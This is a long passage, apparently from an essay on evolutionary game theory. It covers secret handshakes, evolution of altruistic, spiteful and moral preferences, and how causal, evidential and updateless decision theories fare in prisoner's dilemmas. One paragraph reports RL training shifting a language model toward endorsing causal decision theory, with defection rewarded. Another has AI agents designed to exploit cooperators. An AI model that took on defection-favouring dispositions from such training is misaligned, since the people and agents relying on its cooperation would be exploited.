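*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies what happens after forgers have taken over. A group with a different handshake can invade, because the forgers know only the old one. New forgers eventually copy the new handshake, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutation becomes extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average.

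A rough explanation is that such a population spends nearly all its time waiting for the next successful mutant. If a new handshake and a forgery of it take equally long to appear, cooperation and defection last equally long. If forgeries appeared nine times as fast, the population would cooperate only a tenth of the time. The balance therefore depends partly on how much easier it is to copy a handshake than to invent one.

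In Wiseman and Yilankaya's simulations, cooperation can last for long periods when mutation is more common. It generally does better when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection and a lone defector gains little. In some cases, however, a larger reward for lone defection increases cooperation.

Members of file-sharing networks face a similar problem. Some networks admit only acquaintances of existing members, to exclude people who download files without offering any. If such people get in anyway and sharing collapses, the cooperators have to start a new network.

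### Signs that are hard to forge

Altruists could escape the cycle if they had a sign that selfish agents could not copy. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* proposes that social emotions, which sometimes show in people's faces, work as such a sign. On this account, an emotion causes both cooperative behaviour and a visible marker, so an individual cannot suppress the behaviour without changing the marker. This explains how a reliable sign could be evolutionarily stable, provided the link between the emotion, the marker and the behaviour is unbreakable.

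That proviso is open to doubt. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, object that signals such as tightened lips or flashing eyes, and their connection with feelings, evolved too. Mimicry is common among animals, and some people make their living by misleading others about their intentions. A theory that relies on visible feelings must therefore explain why selection has not produced people who can display a feeling without acting on it.

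Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Individuals give up some fitness for greater cognitive sophistication, and a more sophisticated individual can completely deceive a less sophisticated one about its preferences and intentions. Individuals of equal sophistication see each other's preferences. The model has no stable population for games in which mutual cooperation is the most efficient outcome but a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, including the prisoner's dilemma used in this reference. In a later version, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), efficiency is still necessary for stability but no longer sufficient. Visible preferences therefore cannot guarantee lasting cooperation when the ability to see or hide them also evolves.

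Costly signals only partly solve the problem. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports that they sustain some cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but exploiters continue to take advantage of it. The same signals spread cooperation to nearly the whole population in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together and neither gains by abandoning the other. Strong selection can reduce cooperation because it makes exploitative responses to signals more effective.

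In the same model, cooperation does especially well when signals mutate at a moderate rate and the rules for responding to them mutate less often. Altruists can then acquire new signals without losing the habit of helping those who share them. If signals never changed, forgers would always have the same signals to copy, and if the rules changed too often, many of the agents with a new signal would soon stop helping.

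## Which preferences survive when preferences themselves evolve

Agents in the running model inherit a rule for spending their effort, and several different preferences could explain the same rule. People instead seem to inherit likes and dislikes, then work out what to do in situations their ancestors may never have met. If others can tell what someone wants, they may also treat him differently because of it. A preference can therefore affect how many offspring its holder leaves through both his actions and other people's responses, and the preference whose holders leave the most offspring need not be selfish.

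In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari studied which preferences survive, using what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. The method separates an agent's material payoff function, which gives the number of offspring it leaves, from its inherited utility function, which describes what it wants. Agents meet in pairs and play a Nash equilibrium, in which each chooses the act it likes best by its own utility function, given what the other does. The two acts determine the material payoffs, and agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their utility functions. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lists forerunners of the approach from Gary Becker in 1976 to Robert Frank in 1987.

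### Preferences that everyone can see

The standard example is the externality game. Two agents each choose an effort, a for one and a′ for the other, and the first agent's material payoff is:

a(κa′ + m − a)

Here m is the basic return on effort, and κ measures how the other agent's effort changes that return. If two people fish in the same lake, κ is negative, because each fish one catches leaves fewer for the other. If they work as a team and each makes the other more productive, κ is positive.

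Suppose each agent's utility is its own payoff plus α times the other's. An egoist has α = 0, an altruist has a positive α, and a spiteful agent has a negative one, so it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's. An agent with weight α raises its effort until a little more would no longer increase its utility:

m + κa′ − 2a + ακa′ = 0, which gives a = m/2 + (1 + α)κa′/2

In a team with m = 10 and κ = ½, an egoist's best effort is 5 plus a quarter of its partner's effort, while an altruist with α = ⅓ does best with 5 plus a third of its partner's effort. If each partner can see the other's preferences, they settle on the pair of efforts that satisfies both partners' rules. The table gives the material payoff to the agent in each row.

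| | Partner is an egoist | Partner has α = ⅓ | Partner has α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Egoist (α = 0)** | 44.4 | 46.5 | 51.0 |
| **Mild altruist (α = ⅓)** | 44.6 | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| **Full altruist (α = 1)** | 42.9 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

The mild altruist has the highest payoff in every column. When it works with an egoist, it gets less than its partner, 44.6 against 46.5. But when mild altruists are rare, they compete mainly with egoists who work with other egoists and get only 44.4. A population of full altruists does best, with 50 each, but egoists and mild altruists can both invade it.

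The stable weight follows from how residents respond to a mutant. Suppose everyone has weight α. If a mutant raises its effort by one unit, a resident partner raises its own by (1 + α)κ/2, and each unit of the partner's effort adds κa to the mutant's payoff. The mutant's payoff therefore changes at the rate:

(m + κa′ − 2a) + κa × (1 + α)κ/2

The bracket is the direct effect, and the rest comes through the partner's response. Residents are safe from mutants only if this rate is zero at the residents' own effort. Their own rule already makes the bracket equal to −ακa′, and residents who meet each other choose the same effort, so a′ = a. The condition becomes α = (1 + α)κ/2, or:

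α = κ/(2 − κ)

This weight has the same sign as κ. It is ⅓ in the team with κ = ½ and −⅕ in a fishery with κ = −½. Helmut Bester and Güth found the altruistic case in 1998, and Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended it to spite in 2000.

### Why a visible preference works as a commitment

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through the fishery with m = 10 and κ = −½. Two egoists each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. An egoist who meets a spiteful mutant with α = −½ can see that it will fish hard whatever happens. Effort yields less in a crowded lake, so the egoist cuts back to 3.87. The mutant chooses 4.52 and gets 16.02, while the egoist gets 14.98.

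An egoist would like the same result but couldn't get it by announcing that it will fish at 4.52. The other agent knows that if it cut back, the egoist would want to fish a little less than announced. The spiteful agent's announcement is credible because it wants to fish that hard. Altruism helps a team in the same way. A partner who can count on an altruist to work hard finds his own work more productive, so he works harder too.

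These commitments raise payoffs for the team members but lower them for the fishers. Team members with α = ⅓ get 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 in a population of egoists. When all the fishers have the stable weight of −⅕, they get 15.6 each, compared with 16 for egoists. No fisher can gain by being the only one to give up spite, because the others would see this and take more of the fish.

A visible preference has this value only if it gives others a reason to change what they do. In the running model, a gift of effort adds 0.3 offspring whatever the recipient does with its own effort, so κ is in effect zero. An agent gives if 0.3α is greater than 0.2, that is, if α is greater than two thirds, whatever its partner's weight, so an altruist gains nothing by being known as one. But egoists have no advantage over agents who value others' offspring half as much as their own, because both keep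 their effort.

None of this requires the agents to have feelings. Alger compares the economists' results with biologists' work on negotiation, in which two animals each follow an inherited rule for repeatedly adjusting their effort to the other's. A rule of "5 plus a third of my partner's last effort" would lead to the same outcome as mild altruism in the team.

Egoists are vulnerable in many other games too. Alger reports a result by Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel that some non-egoistic preference can invade a population of egoists in a wide class of games where efforts vary smoothly and preferences are visible. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* also looks for general conditions, but it follows how the whole distribution of preferences changes over time instead of testing one population for stability.

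But the formula for α depends on which mutants can appear. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible utility function and found that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. The mild altruists in the team get 46.9 each when 50 is possible, so their outcome is not efficient. Mutants could use the secret handshake again, copying the altruists' behaviour when paired with them and working harder with one another.

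### Hidden preferences

If nobody can see what anyone else wants, a preference changes only its holder's behaviour. The egoists in the fishery don't know that the mutant is spiteful, so they keep fishing at an effort of 4. The mutant's preferred response is 4.5, which gives it a payoff of 15.75, less than the 16 that egoists get when they meet each other. Egoists can also invade the team of mild altruists. The altruists each put in 7.5 and get 46.9, but an unrecognised egoist among them puts in 6.9 and gets 47.3.

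Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, established this generally in 2001. In a large population that pairs off at random, rare mutants hardly affect what the residents expect, so the residents behave almost as before. An egoist's action already earns the highest payoff against that behaviour, so a mutant that acts differently can do no better.

This argument gives stronger support for the survival of egoists' behavior than for the survival of their preferences, because mutants with different preferences can make the same choices. Alger calls these mutants "behavioral alikes" and excludes them from her version of the theorem. The argument also fails in many games when the population is small, because a few mutants can then change what residents do.

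Material self-interest may not settle behaviour either. Suppose that in a stag hunt each hunter gets 1 by hunting hare and 3 if both hunt stag, but a lone stag hunter gets 0. Egoists may all hunt stag or all hunt hare, and in either case none gains by changing alone. Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are hidden, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium, where any agent who changes alone does worse, is stable. All hunting hare is a strict equilibrium, so a population can remain stuck there.

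Real agents usually have partial knowledge of each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues found that, for outcomes in which nobody randomises, both results largely hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. The exception is that even a slight chance of seeing preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium. In the game of Low and High from the previous section, suppose that both agents see each other's preferences in a share p of meetings and neither does in the rest. Mutants who choose High only when they recognise each other average 1 + px, where x is their share of the population. Agents who always choose Low get 1, so the mutants have an advantage at any p above zero.

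In the externality game, mild altruism fades more gradually. The stable weight for the team members with κ = ½ falls from 0.33 to about 0.15 if they see each other's weights in half of their meetings, and to about 0.03 if they see them in one meeting in ten.

How visible preferences are probably depends on the relationship. Relatives can watch one another for years, and DiGiovanni and colleagues cite theorems in which players who meet repeatedly and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to predict each other's behaviour accurately. But preferences can be faked, just as signs can, and an egoist in the team gains if its partner mistakes it for an altruist.

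### Assortment and *homo moralis*

Everything so far in this section has assumed that agents pair off at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let agents meet their own type more often than chance would allow. The utility function they found to be stable is:

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × the payoff if the other acted the same way

They call an agent with this function *homo moralis*, and k is its degree of morality. The agent is an egoist at k = 0, and at k = 1 it does whatever would give it the highest payoff if everyone did the same, which resembles Kant's instruction to act only on maxims one could will to be universal laws. The stable degree of morality equals the assortment, r.

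In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent who expects the other to cooperate values cooperation at 3. It values defection at 5(1 − k) + 1 × k = 5 − 4k, where 5 is its payoff if the other cooperates as expected, 1 is its payoff if the other also defects, and k is the weight it gives to the second case.

| The other agent's act | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | *Homo moralis* cooperates if |
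|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3 | 5 − 4k | k is at least ½ |
| **Defects** | 3k | 1 | k is at least ⅓ |

If agents cannot randomize between cooperating and defecting, a population of *homo moralis* therefore sustains cooperation only if k is at least ½. Below ⅓, everyone defects. Between ⅓ and ½, each agent prefers to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so they cannot all settle on the same act.

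The stable k equals r because, at that value, *homo moralis* makes the same calculation that determines a rare mutant's success. Suppose everyone cooperates and a few defectors appear. A defector meets another defector with probability r and gets 1, and otherwise meets a cooperator and gets 5, so it averages 5 − 4r. A resident with k = r assigns defection the same value. If r is at least ½, defectors have no advantage over cooperators, and residents therefore see no advantage in defecting. In Alger and Weibull's 2012 version of *Homo Moralis*, the moral preferences "preempt mutants" in this way.

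In the running model, giving reduces the offspring of *homo moralis* by 0.2, and it would receive 0.3 if the other gave too. It therefore gives if 0.3k is greater than 0.2. When k = r, this condition is Hamilton's rule, rb > c. Assortment was 0.81 in the groups with 95 and 5 altruists, so *homo moralis* with k = r would give there, but an egoist would not.

Alger and Weibull conclude that selection works against pure egoists wherever assortment is positive and an agent's payoff depends on what others do. Both conditions are common. People often deal with relatives, neighbours, and those who share their religion or went to the same school, and people can inherit preferences culturally as well as genetically. *Homo moralis* also behaves like many people in laboratory experiments, for example by sharing money with a stranger who can't demand it. However, Alger and Weibull didn't fit their model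 to the experimental data in detail.

When related agents can see each other's preferences, both assortment and commitment affect which preferences survive. Suppose each agent cares about its own payoff plus α times the other's. The stable α equals their relatedness, r, if one agent's effort doesn't affect the return on the other's. It is higher than r if effort by one raises the other's return, and lower if it reduces it. Alger suggests that this may have made families more generous in some regions than in others. For example, Arctic whaling required teamwork, but on a farm one relative's work may have reduced the need for another's.

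### Moralists and altruists

*Homo moralis* with k = r often acts exactly like an altruist with α = r. In the running model, both give when r is greater than two thirds. They differ in the stag hunt. Suppose everyone hunts hare and r is ½. *Homo moralis* values stag at half of 0 plus half of 3, or 1.5, and hare at 1, so it hunts stag. An altruist keeps hunting hare however much he cares about his partner, because hunting stag alone would give him nothing and his partner the same hare. Rare mutants who hunt stag would meet each other half the time and average 1.5, while the hare hunters get 1. Such mutants can therefore invade a population of altruists who have settled on hare, whereas a population of *homo moralis* never settles there.

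*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) questions whether *homo moralis* is as stable as Alger and Weibull's theorem implies. In its counterexample, two agents with an assortment of ½ contribute to a common product, and the larger contribution counts for more. *Homo moralis* contributes 1.5 and has a payoff of 3.75. A mutant that contributes 1.45 half the time and 1.55 the other half has a payoff of about 3.75124. The mutant does better because unequal contributions produce slightly more than equal ones with the same average, and two mutants who randomise independently sometimes contribute unequally.

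Admitting only mutants whose utility functions are concave where the population settles fixes the error, which Akdeniz and colleagues call "relatively minor", because such mutants never have two separate favourite efforts with a worse one in between. They also found a gap in the treatment of behavioural alikes. A mutant may act exactly like *homo moralis* while it is vanishingly rare, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but act differently once it has any share of the population. In one of their examples, such a mutant with a share ε has an advantage of ε²/4, which is only 0.0025 at a share of a tenth.

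Randomising causes more trouble in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that r and k are both ½, and that *homo moralis* imagines the other agent making the same choice as it does on each occasion. It then always cooperates and gets 3. Altruists with α = ½ who enter this population cooperate a third of the time and average 3.11, so they spread. They gain because when two of them meet, one often defects while the other cooperates. Such a pair gets 5 in total, which is more than 4, the average of the totals for two cooperators (6) and two defectors (2).

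*Homo moralis* could instead imagine the other player cooperating with the same probability but randomizing independently. With k = ½, it would then cooperate two thirds of the time. Altruists with α = ½ do the same when they make up the whole population, and neither type can displace the other. Everyone averages 2.56 and would do better if all cooperated, but an agent that always cooperated would average only 2.5 among them. When players randomize independently, full cooperation is stable only if r is at least two thirds.

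Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023) that the same choice arises generally. They no longer say the theorem is wrong, but they point out a loophole in its definition of stability. *Homo moralis* counts as stable if it does better than mutants in every equilibrium, so it passes by default when there are no equilibria, which happens in some games if players can't randomise. Letting players randomise closes the loophole. If *homo moralis* then imagines others making the same choices as it does, it can behave very differently from an altruist, but altruists can invade. If it instead imagines others randomising with the same odds, mutants can't invade, but every equilibrium among its own kind is also an equilibrium among altruists.

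The moralists' weakness is clearest when two agents can take different roles. Suppose two neighbours keep watch for danger, and a coin decides who takes the main watch. Each gets four times the greater effort, minus the square of his own. With k = ½, the moralist on main watch puts in 2. His neighbour gives weight to what would happen if both did as he does, so he puts in 1, which benefits nobody. Their average payoff is 5.5. Altruists with α = ½ put in 3 and 0 and average 7.5. When r is ½, a few altruists among the moralists average 6.5, more than the moralists' 5.5, so they can take over.

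Altruism may not always beat morality, because altruists can still get stuck hunting hare in the stag hunt. But a distinct preference for doing what everyone should do seems less likely to have evolved than the original theorem suggests. Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment and hidden preferences explain why humans in particular have morality. Human groups are about as closely related as those of other primates, although the cultural differences between groups are larger than the genetic ones. People also extend morality to strangers, and they are unusually good at working out what others want, so their preferences are less hidden than those of other animals.

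### What it costs to have a preference

Agents in the externality game respond to the preferences they see in others, which makes egoists easy to exploit. A fisher whose effort stayed at 4 regardless of the other's preference would give a spiteful agent no reason to fish harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues added agents like this, each with one fixed effort that others can see.

With no penalty for complexity, the fixed agents make the outcome indeterminate. Suppose everyone in the fishery has the stable weight of −⅕ and so chooses an effort of 4.17. A mutant that always chooses 4.17 gets the same payoff, so it can spread by chance. Egoists can likewise spread by chance in a population that always chooses 4, because they also choose 4 when they meet one another or one of these fixed agents.

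Working out the best response to each opponent probably takes a larger or busier brain than repeating one act. If that reduces an agent's payoff even slightly, spite is no longer stable, because agents who always choose 4.17 do slightly better than the spiteful agents they imitate. But once such agents are common, nobody adjusts to their opponent, and a mutant that always chooses 3.96 gets 15.67, compared with their 15.62. The only fixed effort that is a best reply to itself is 4, the egoists' equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that under these conditions the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to always make the equilibrium choice, which an agent can do without having any preferences, even though the behavior is selfish.

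Real agents play many games, and an agent with fixed acts needs a different act for each, while an agent with a utility function can use a single weight α in all of them. To compare the two, DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten agents who played two externality games with different values of κ. Agents lost a set amount of fitness for each fixed act they stored. An agent with a utility function lost that amount only once, plus a much smaller amount for the reasoning. In each of 30 rounds, agents usually switched to the strategy that did best against a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy.

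When the penalty for each stored act was high enough, the population settled on a single weight, which was usually not zero. In one experiment, κ was almost zero in the first game and ranged from −0.9 to 0.9 in the second. The sign and strength of the weight followed the second game's κ, except that agents became egoists when that κ was within about 0.1 of zero. When it was −0.01, the games were so similar that one fixed act worked for both.

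Uncommon situations sometimes had a large influence. When competitive games had a strongly negative κ (−0.75) and the others a weakly positive one (0.05), agents became spiteful even if only about a tenth of their games were competitive. Strong teamwork likewise made agents altruistic even when it was uncommon. With equal numbers of games at κ = −½ and κ = ½, agents became mildly altruistic. An agent with one weight for every game will therefore be too kind in some and too spiteful in others, as people sometimes seem to be.

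The simulation shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for each stored act at about the lowest value that reliably produced agents with utility functions, which was 100 to 200 times the penalty for reasoning. They defend the ratio by arguing that a brain has to acquire general reasoning only once, but has to learn and store every habit separately and recognise when to use it. The penalties were still small compared with the payoffs, a little over 1% at most in games with κ = −½ or ½.

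Complexity explains why agents might have a general preference instead of a list of acts. It doesn't explain why they care about others, because an egoist with a utility function incurs the same complexity penalties as an altruist or a spiteful agent. The weight an agent places on others still depends on whether those others can see it.

### When selection leads to strict selfishness

The two-stage argument ended with selfish agents because agents met at random in a large population and nobody could tell who was selfish. Under these conditions, selfish behaviour also wins in the externality game, whether κ is positive or negative. If preferences are visible, selfishness remains stable among agents with a weight α only when one agent's effort doesn't affect the return on another's. With any assortment, selection favours some regard for others in most games, although a strong enough incentive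 to commit to spite can outweigh this effect when preferences are visible.

The weight α also gives a scale between selfishness and loyalty. At α = 0, each agent cares only about its own payoff. If two agents both have α = 1, each wants to maximize the sum of their payoffs, so they rank every outcome the same way, as loyal A-bearers do. Intermediate weights are still indexical, because each agent gives its own payoff more weight than the other's. In the groups with 95 and 5 altruists, r is 0.81, and an agent with that weight would value a neighbour's offspring at 81% of its own. It would give its effort away just as a fully loyal agent would, but the two would act differently in a harder choice, such as whether to give up 0.27 offspring to add 0.3 to a neighbour's, which only the fully loyal agent would do.

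None of these models explains where the pointer to oneself comes from. Each starts with a utility function that already includes the agent's own payoff, and shows only how much weight selection favors giving to everyone else's. We still need the argument that a pointer outlasts a fixed target to explain why agents give their own payoff the most weight.

Assortment may itself depend on preferences. Wang and Wu (2025), in a later version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let agents choose whom to interact with. The preferences that are stable in this model combine a liking for one's own type with a concern for efficiency, and agents with these preferences create the assortment that keeps the preferences stable. Random meeting is therefore a strong assumption wherever animals can recognise and refuse partners.

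Cooperation at k = ½ does not show that an agent has moral preferences either. An egoist who follows evidential decision theory might think there is a chance k that his partner will make the same choice as he does, whatever that choice is. He would then value defection at 5 − 4k and cooperation with a cooperator at 3, as *homo moralis* does, even though he cares only about his own payoff. Selection could therefore produce the same cooperation by changing how agents choose instead of what they want.

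## How decision theories fare against one another in one-shot games

If selection can change how agents choose, the inherited trait can be a decision theory. Suppose every agent inherits CDT, EDT or UDT from its parent and cares only about its own payoff, which is the number of offspring it has. The agents play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

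### When like meets like

If agents pair off at random, cooperators and defectors have the same chance of meeting a cooperator, and defectors always do better. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, considered populations in which encounters are correlated. A type's fitness then depends on conditional probabilities:

fitness of type S = sum over all types T of P(partner is T | I am S) × E(S, T)

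The *Logic of Decision* in the title is a book by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is a standard form of EDT. Jeffrey values an act in the same way, weighting each possible state of the world by its probability given the act. CDT counts a correlation between act and state only if the act causes the state. Skyrms argued that Jeffrey's theory is the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters.

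If half the population cooperates and assortment, r, is 0.6, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Cooperators average 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and defectors average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Cooperation therefore spreads, although every cooperator would have got more by defecting against the same partner. This means selection can favour an act that CDT always rules out. With perfect assortment, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 1, the same values an evidential decision theorist assigns to the two acts when he plays against an exact copy of himself.

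### Where the resemblance to EDT ends

Skyrms's formula describes frequencies in a population, and its members don't need to know them. An animal that cooperates by reflex has the same fitness as one that cooperates after working out what its choice reveals about its partner. Cooperation spreads in the example, but it may or may not come from EDT.

EDT can also recommend a different choice once an agent learns more about itself. Suppose an evidential theorist in the same population takes a genetic test before choosing and learns that he carries the variant common among cooperators. His choice now gives him no further evidence about his partner, whom he expects to cooperate with probability 0.8 whatever he does. Cooperating is worth 2.4 to him and defecting is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so he defects. But if every carrier took the test and reasoned this way, they would all defect and get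 1 whenever they met one another. An updateless agent would ignore the test, because before taking it, the policy of cooperating whatever the result had the higher expected payoff.

In other cases EDT takes account of a correlation that doesn't affect which theory selection favors. In the smoking lesion, a standard problem for EDT, an inherited lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking adds 0.1 offspring, the lesion removes 0.5, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. An evidential theorist who applies these figures to himself expects a change of 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3 offspring if he smokes and −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 if he abstains. He therefore abstains, but this doesn't remove the lesion. CDT families smoke, so if they carry the lesion as often as EDT families, they leave 0.1 more offspring per member and selection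 favors them.

Defenders of EDT reply that a man who notices his urge to smoke already has the bad news, so smoking adds none. On this reply he has no reason to abstain, but the same argument led him to defect after the genetic test.

The outcome also depends on whether selection compares whole types or single acts. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI model by making rewarded behaviour more likely, may compare single acts. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that, after such training, the language model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory in 1,000 samples. One possible reason is that two runs of the same model sometimes give different answers. When they do, the run that defects gets the higher reward, so training could strengthen defection even though two cooperating runs would each get more than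 two defecting ones.

### A few causal theorists among many updateless ones

UDT agents avoid the mistake with the genetic test, but they have a weakness that CDT agents can exploit. Wei Dai described it in a comment on a post by Yudkowsky (2009), *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is related to UDT. TDT agents choose as if they controlled the result of a calculation, and with it the behaviour of everyone who performs it. TDT and UDT agents make the same choices in the game that follows.

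Two AIs run TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. You design a third, and the TDT agents see its code. A host then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, without telling either whom it faces. In this version, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while its partner gets 0. If you submit a CDT agent, a TDT agent that is picked has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent. It expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your CDT agent defects and gets 6 when it plays. If you submit another TDT agent, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5 when it plays. Even a designer who follows TDT would therefore submit a CDT agent.

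Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven open problems, including a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in a mixed population. Most agents follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and they are paired at random without knowing which type they face. Let p be the share of UDT agents, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each UDT agent knows that the other UDT agents will choose as it does and that CDT agents will defect. UDT agents average 3p if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate if p is greater than 1/3. A CDT agent then gets 5 against a UDT agent and 1 against another CDT agent, so it averages 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

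| UDT share | UDT agents | Payoff to UDT | Payoff to CDT | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | cooperate | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| **60%** | cooperate | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.44 |
| **40%** | cooperate | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.04 |
| **30%** | defect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

CDT agents spread until the UDT share falls to one third. If payoffs are numbers of offspring and a food shortage keeps the population at a constant size, a UDT share of 90% falls to 31% in five generations. Everyone then defects, so neither theory does better than the other, and their shares change only by chance. If chance raises the UDT share above a third, UDT agents cooperate again and their share falls.

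The figures assume that all UDT agents settle on one definite act. If each could randomise independently, they would start defecting some of the time when their share fell to one half, and would stop cooperating altogether only when it fell to one quarter. CDT agents would still do better as long as there was any cooperation.

If agents in the running model meet in pairs, UDT agents average 1 + 0.3p when they give their effort away, where p is their share of the population, and 1.2 when they keep it. They therefore give only if they make up more than two thirds of the population. A CDT agent always keeps its effort, so it averages 0.2 more than the UDT agents who give. Starting from one agent in a thousand, CDT agents would take about 43 generations to reach a third of the population, at which point the UDT agents would stop giving.

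### What assortment changes

With assortment, a UDT agent meets another with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a CDT agent meets a UDT agent with probability (1 − r)p. While UDT agents cooperate, the payoffs are:

- UDT: 3 × [r + (1 − r)p]
- CDT: 1 + 4 × (1 − r)p

When nearly everyone follows UDT, a rare CDT agent is like a rare defector among *homo moralis*, so UDT resists invasion only if r exceeds ½. When nearly everyone follows CDT, a rare UDT agent that cooperates gets 3r while the CDT agents get 1, so UDT can invade if r exceeds ⅓. Between these values the two theories coexist, and setting their payoffs equal gives the share of UDT agents, p = (3r − 1)/(1 − r).

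| Assortment (r) | UDT share where the population settles | Payoff to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **0.35** | 7.7% | 1.2 |
| **0.40** | 33.3% | 1.8 |
| **0.45** | 63.6% | 2.4 |
| **above 0.50** | 100% | 3.0 |

The theories can coexist because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. As UDT spreads, CDT agents meet more cooperators, so the average gain from defecting grows. In the running model, a gift is worth the same whatever the recipient does, so there is no range in which the theories coexist. UDT can both invade and resist invasion if r exceeds ⅔.

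Full siblings, with r = ½, are on the borderline in the prisoner's dilemma. A population whose members interact mostly with more distant relatives would contain some followers of each theory, or would end up defecting if r were below ⅓.

### Whether the fault lies with UDT

In the 2023 discussion, a participant posting as cousin_it argued that the majority is at a disadvantage because its members care about more people, not because of their decision theory. Suppose two groups enter the dilemma, and each adopts the strategy that maximises its own members' average score. One group has 90% of the players. When the smaller group defects, members of the larger group get 2.7 by cooperating with everyone and 1 by defecting. When the larger group cooperates, members of the smaller group get 4.6 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The resulting payoffs are the same as before, although both groups coordinate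 equally well. On this view, no member of the larger group would want to switch to selfishness, since that would make the group worse off.

Wei Dai answered that the case isn't symmetrical, because a TDT agent playing with two CDT agents does no better than they do. The algebra supports this. A UDT minority of 10% would average 0.3 by cooperating, so its members defect and get 1 like everyone else. Both men are partly right, because the size of the group whose choices are correlated determines who gains when the types are mixed, and the decision theory determines whether there is any cooperation to exploit. A CDT majority never cooperates, so a minority playing against it has nothing to exploit.

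In his 2009 reply, Yudkowsky had already suggested that membership of a small correlated group might be a resource. A player whose choice is linked to few others risks less by defecting. But he doubted that anyone could join such a group on purpose, because others with the same reasons would make the same move and stay correlated with that player. This is a good argument that a UDT agent can't make itself an exception by deliberating. It doesn't apply to a mutation, which changes one agent's decision theory for no reason that the others share.

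Other participants in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* attributed the CDT agents' advantage to disguise. One said it is always good to be someone whom others think they are correlated with, when you know they aren't. Another compared it to tricking people about your own code. Wei Dai replied that nobody in his example is tricked, since the UDT agents can know exactly how many CDT agents there are and still prefer averaging 2.7 to averaging 1. He is right that they hold no false belief, but the advantage depends on their not knowing which individuals are CDT agents. If they recognised every CDT agent and defected against it, they would average 1 + 2p and CDT agents would get 1. Partial recognition would also help, and accuracy above one half would be enough to resist a rare CDT agent.

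Another reply was that UDT agents would defect if relative success mattered to them. If a small lead lets CDT agents gain further advantages and eventually take over the world, cooperating with them is a mistake even when 90% of the agents use UDT. If the game is the only thing that will ever happen, cooperating is best for the UDT agents, even though the CDT agents do better.

Both cases can arise in evolution. Suppose the population that starts at 90% UDT can grow without limit. After five generations in which the UDT agents cooperate, each original UDT agent has about 42 descendants, compared with one if everyone had defected. Each original CDT agent has about 830, but this doesn't reduce the number of UDT descendants. If the food supply is fixed, however, cooperating shrinks the UDT share of the population from 90% to 31%, whereas defecting would have kept it at 90%. UDT agents who want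 many descendants should therefore cooperate while the population can grow and defect once it can't.

Defecting doesn't get rid of the CDT agents, though. Yudkowsky considered TDT agents that refuse to cooperate if someone submits a CDT player, which would give a designer a reason to submit TDT instead. He was unsure whether this threat works, because the designer might commit before the TDT agents did, and the theory didn't determine who goes first. In evolution, a mutation can't respond to a threat, and both types get 1 when everyone defects, so the threat can stop CDT agents from spreading but can't make them rarer.

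The example also weakens an argument for UDT. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's review of a close relative of UDT, reports that functional decision theory's supporters think we should judge behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that test, UDT is better if we compare a population of UDT agents, who get 3 each, with a population of CDT agents, who get 1 each. But a single CDT agent who switched to UDT in a population that was 90% UDT would go from 4.6 to about 2.7. Wei Dai concluded that CDT agents don't always want to become more like UDT agents, which removes one of the main reasons for seeing UDT as a clear advance.

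### Haggling instead of copying

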